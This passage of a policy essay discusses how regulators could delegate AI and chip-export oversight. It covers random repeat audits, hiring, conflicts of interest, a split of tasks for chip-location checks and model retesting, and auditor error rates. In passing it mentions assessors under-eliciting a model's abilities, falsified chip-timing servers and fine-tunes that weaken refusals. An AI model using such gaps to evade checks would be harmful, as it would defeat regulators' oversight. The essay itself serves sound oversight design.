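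Repeat visits give an auditor a reason to be honest even when the regulator can afford only a few. If BIS repeats one visit in ten at random, an auditor who files five false reports in a year has a

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

chance that inspectors return to at least one of those sites. For 20 false reports the chance is 88 per cent. Losing accreditation would end the auditor's business, so these odds should deter most firms.

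The lesson applies better to chips than to models. A second inspector can check whether a pollution reading or a serial number is right. But an assessor who makes a half-hearted attempt to bring out a model's abilities can still record the results accurately. To catch the poor testing, the government would have to hide an ability in a model and see whether the assessor finds it, which is a harder check.

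Auditors can't replace the government's own technical staff. Pahlka describes a California benefits department that had spent 11 years trying to buy a new computer system, while none of its 5,000 staff understood how all the parts of the old one worked together. A regulator that outsourced all its testing could end up in the same position, good at writing contracts but unable to judge the auditors' reports.

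### Hiring, pay and former employers

Hiring rules can keep out the people a testing body needs. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer didn't recognise the programming tools on his CV and rejected him. When the team intervened, personnel staff advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then reapply. He got the job after increasingly senior officials stepped in. Pahlka recommends letting experts in the field assess applicants, which led to better hires when the US government tried it.

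Pahlka thinks pay matters less than people assume, because most agencies need staff who can use AI models and few who can build them. Pay matters more for a body that tests frontier models, since it competes with the developers for the same engineers. UK AISI has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service but far below what the leading AI companies can offer.

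People also move between government and AI developers. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the American centre in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic in 2025. Hiring from developers brings in people who know how those companies test their models. But an official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to treat it gently, and nobody has shown publicly how often this affects results.

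Conflicts of interest are more dangerous in an official who decides licences than in one who runs one test among several. US ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving an employer they left within the past year, so a former OpenAI engineer could start by testing models from the other companies that have agreements with CAISI. Stricter limits on later employment make sense for the people who sign the final decisions, but applying them to every tester would make recruitment even harder.

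### Dividing the work for two rules

The table shows one way governments could divide the work under a US rule on chip location and an EU rule on retesting modified models. Neither rule exists in this form. The Chip Security Act's provisions are still before Congress, and EU law has no general requirement to retest models after small modifications.

| Task | Chip location checks | Retesting of modified models |
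|---|---|---|
| Define | BIS engineers and lawyers set the distance limit and the number of missed replies that require a report | AI Office engineers and lawyers decide which changes need a test and what the test must include |
| Measure | Chip makers run the firmware and most of the servers, and BIS runs a few servers itself | The modifier tests its own version, and the original developer tests worst-case fine-tunes before publishing weights |
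| Verify | Accredited auditors visit sites, and BIS inspectors repeat one visit in ten | Assessors assigned by the Office check a sample, and its own engineers repeat some of those tests |
| Decide | A BIS official who took no part in the inspection | A Commission official outside the testing unit |
| Review | The Government Accountability Office, which reports to Congress | The scientific panel, in a public report |

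Measurement is the riskiest chip-control task to delegate. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers run the timing servers, at an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The makers can easily afford this, but companies whose sales depend on clean results would then hold all the raw data. Anyone who took control of a server could also falsify the times. BIS could run a few servers of its own near the riskiest borders and compare their readings with the makers'. It would need only the chips' public keys, so the makers wouldn't have to reveal any secrets.

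Retesting takes more judgement at every stage, so the AI Office would need its own engineers for more of the work. They would have to fine-tune models to learn which changes weaken refusals, then update the required test when they find a new failure. A firm that modified a model and reported a problem early could get time to fix it before any penalty, much as pilots who report problems do. The Office's channels for complaints and whistleblowers could help it find firms that don't report problems.

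The testers and the official who decides should write separate documents. The testers might report that the share of answers that were harmful rose from 2 to 4 per cent, and state how large a rise their test could have missed. The official would then explain whether that rise is acceptable for, say, a tool that summarises medical notes. If the model later causes harm, a reviewer can see whether the measurement was wrong or the official accepted too much risk.

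Reviewers also need several years of records of disagreements between auditors and inspectors. If BIS repeated 20 visits and its inspectors contradicted the auditor three times, the measured error rate would be 15 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie between about 3 and 38 per cent. If it repeated 100 visits and found the same rate, the range would narrow to roughly 9 to 24 per cent. Reviewers should be able to send such findings to the engineers who wrote the standard, with a deadline for them to change it or explain in public why they won't.
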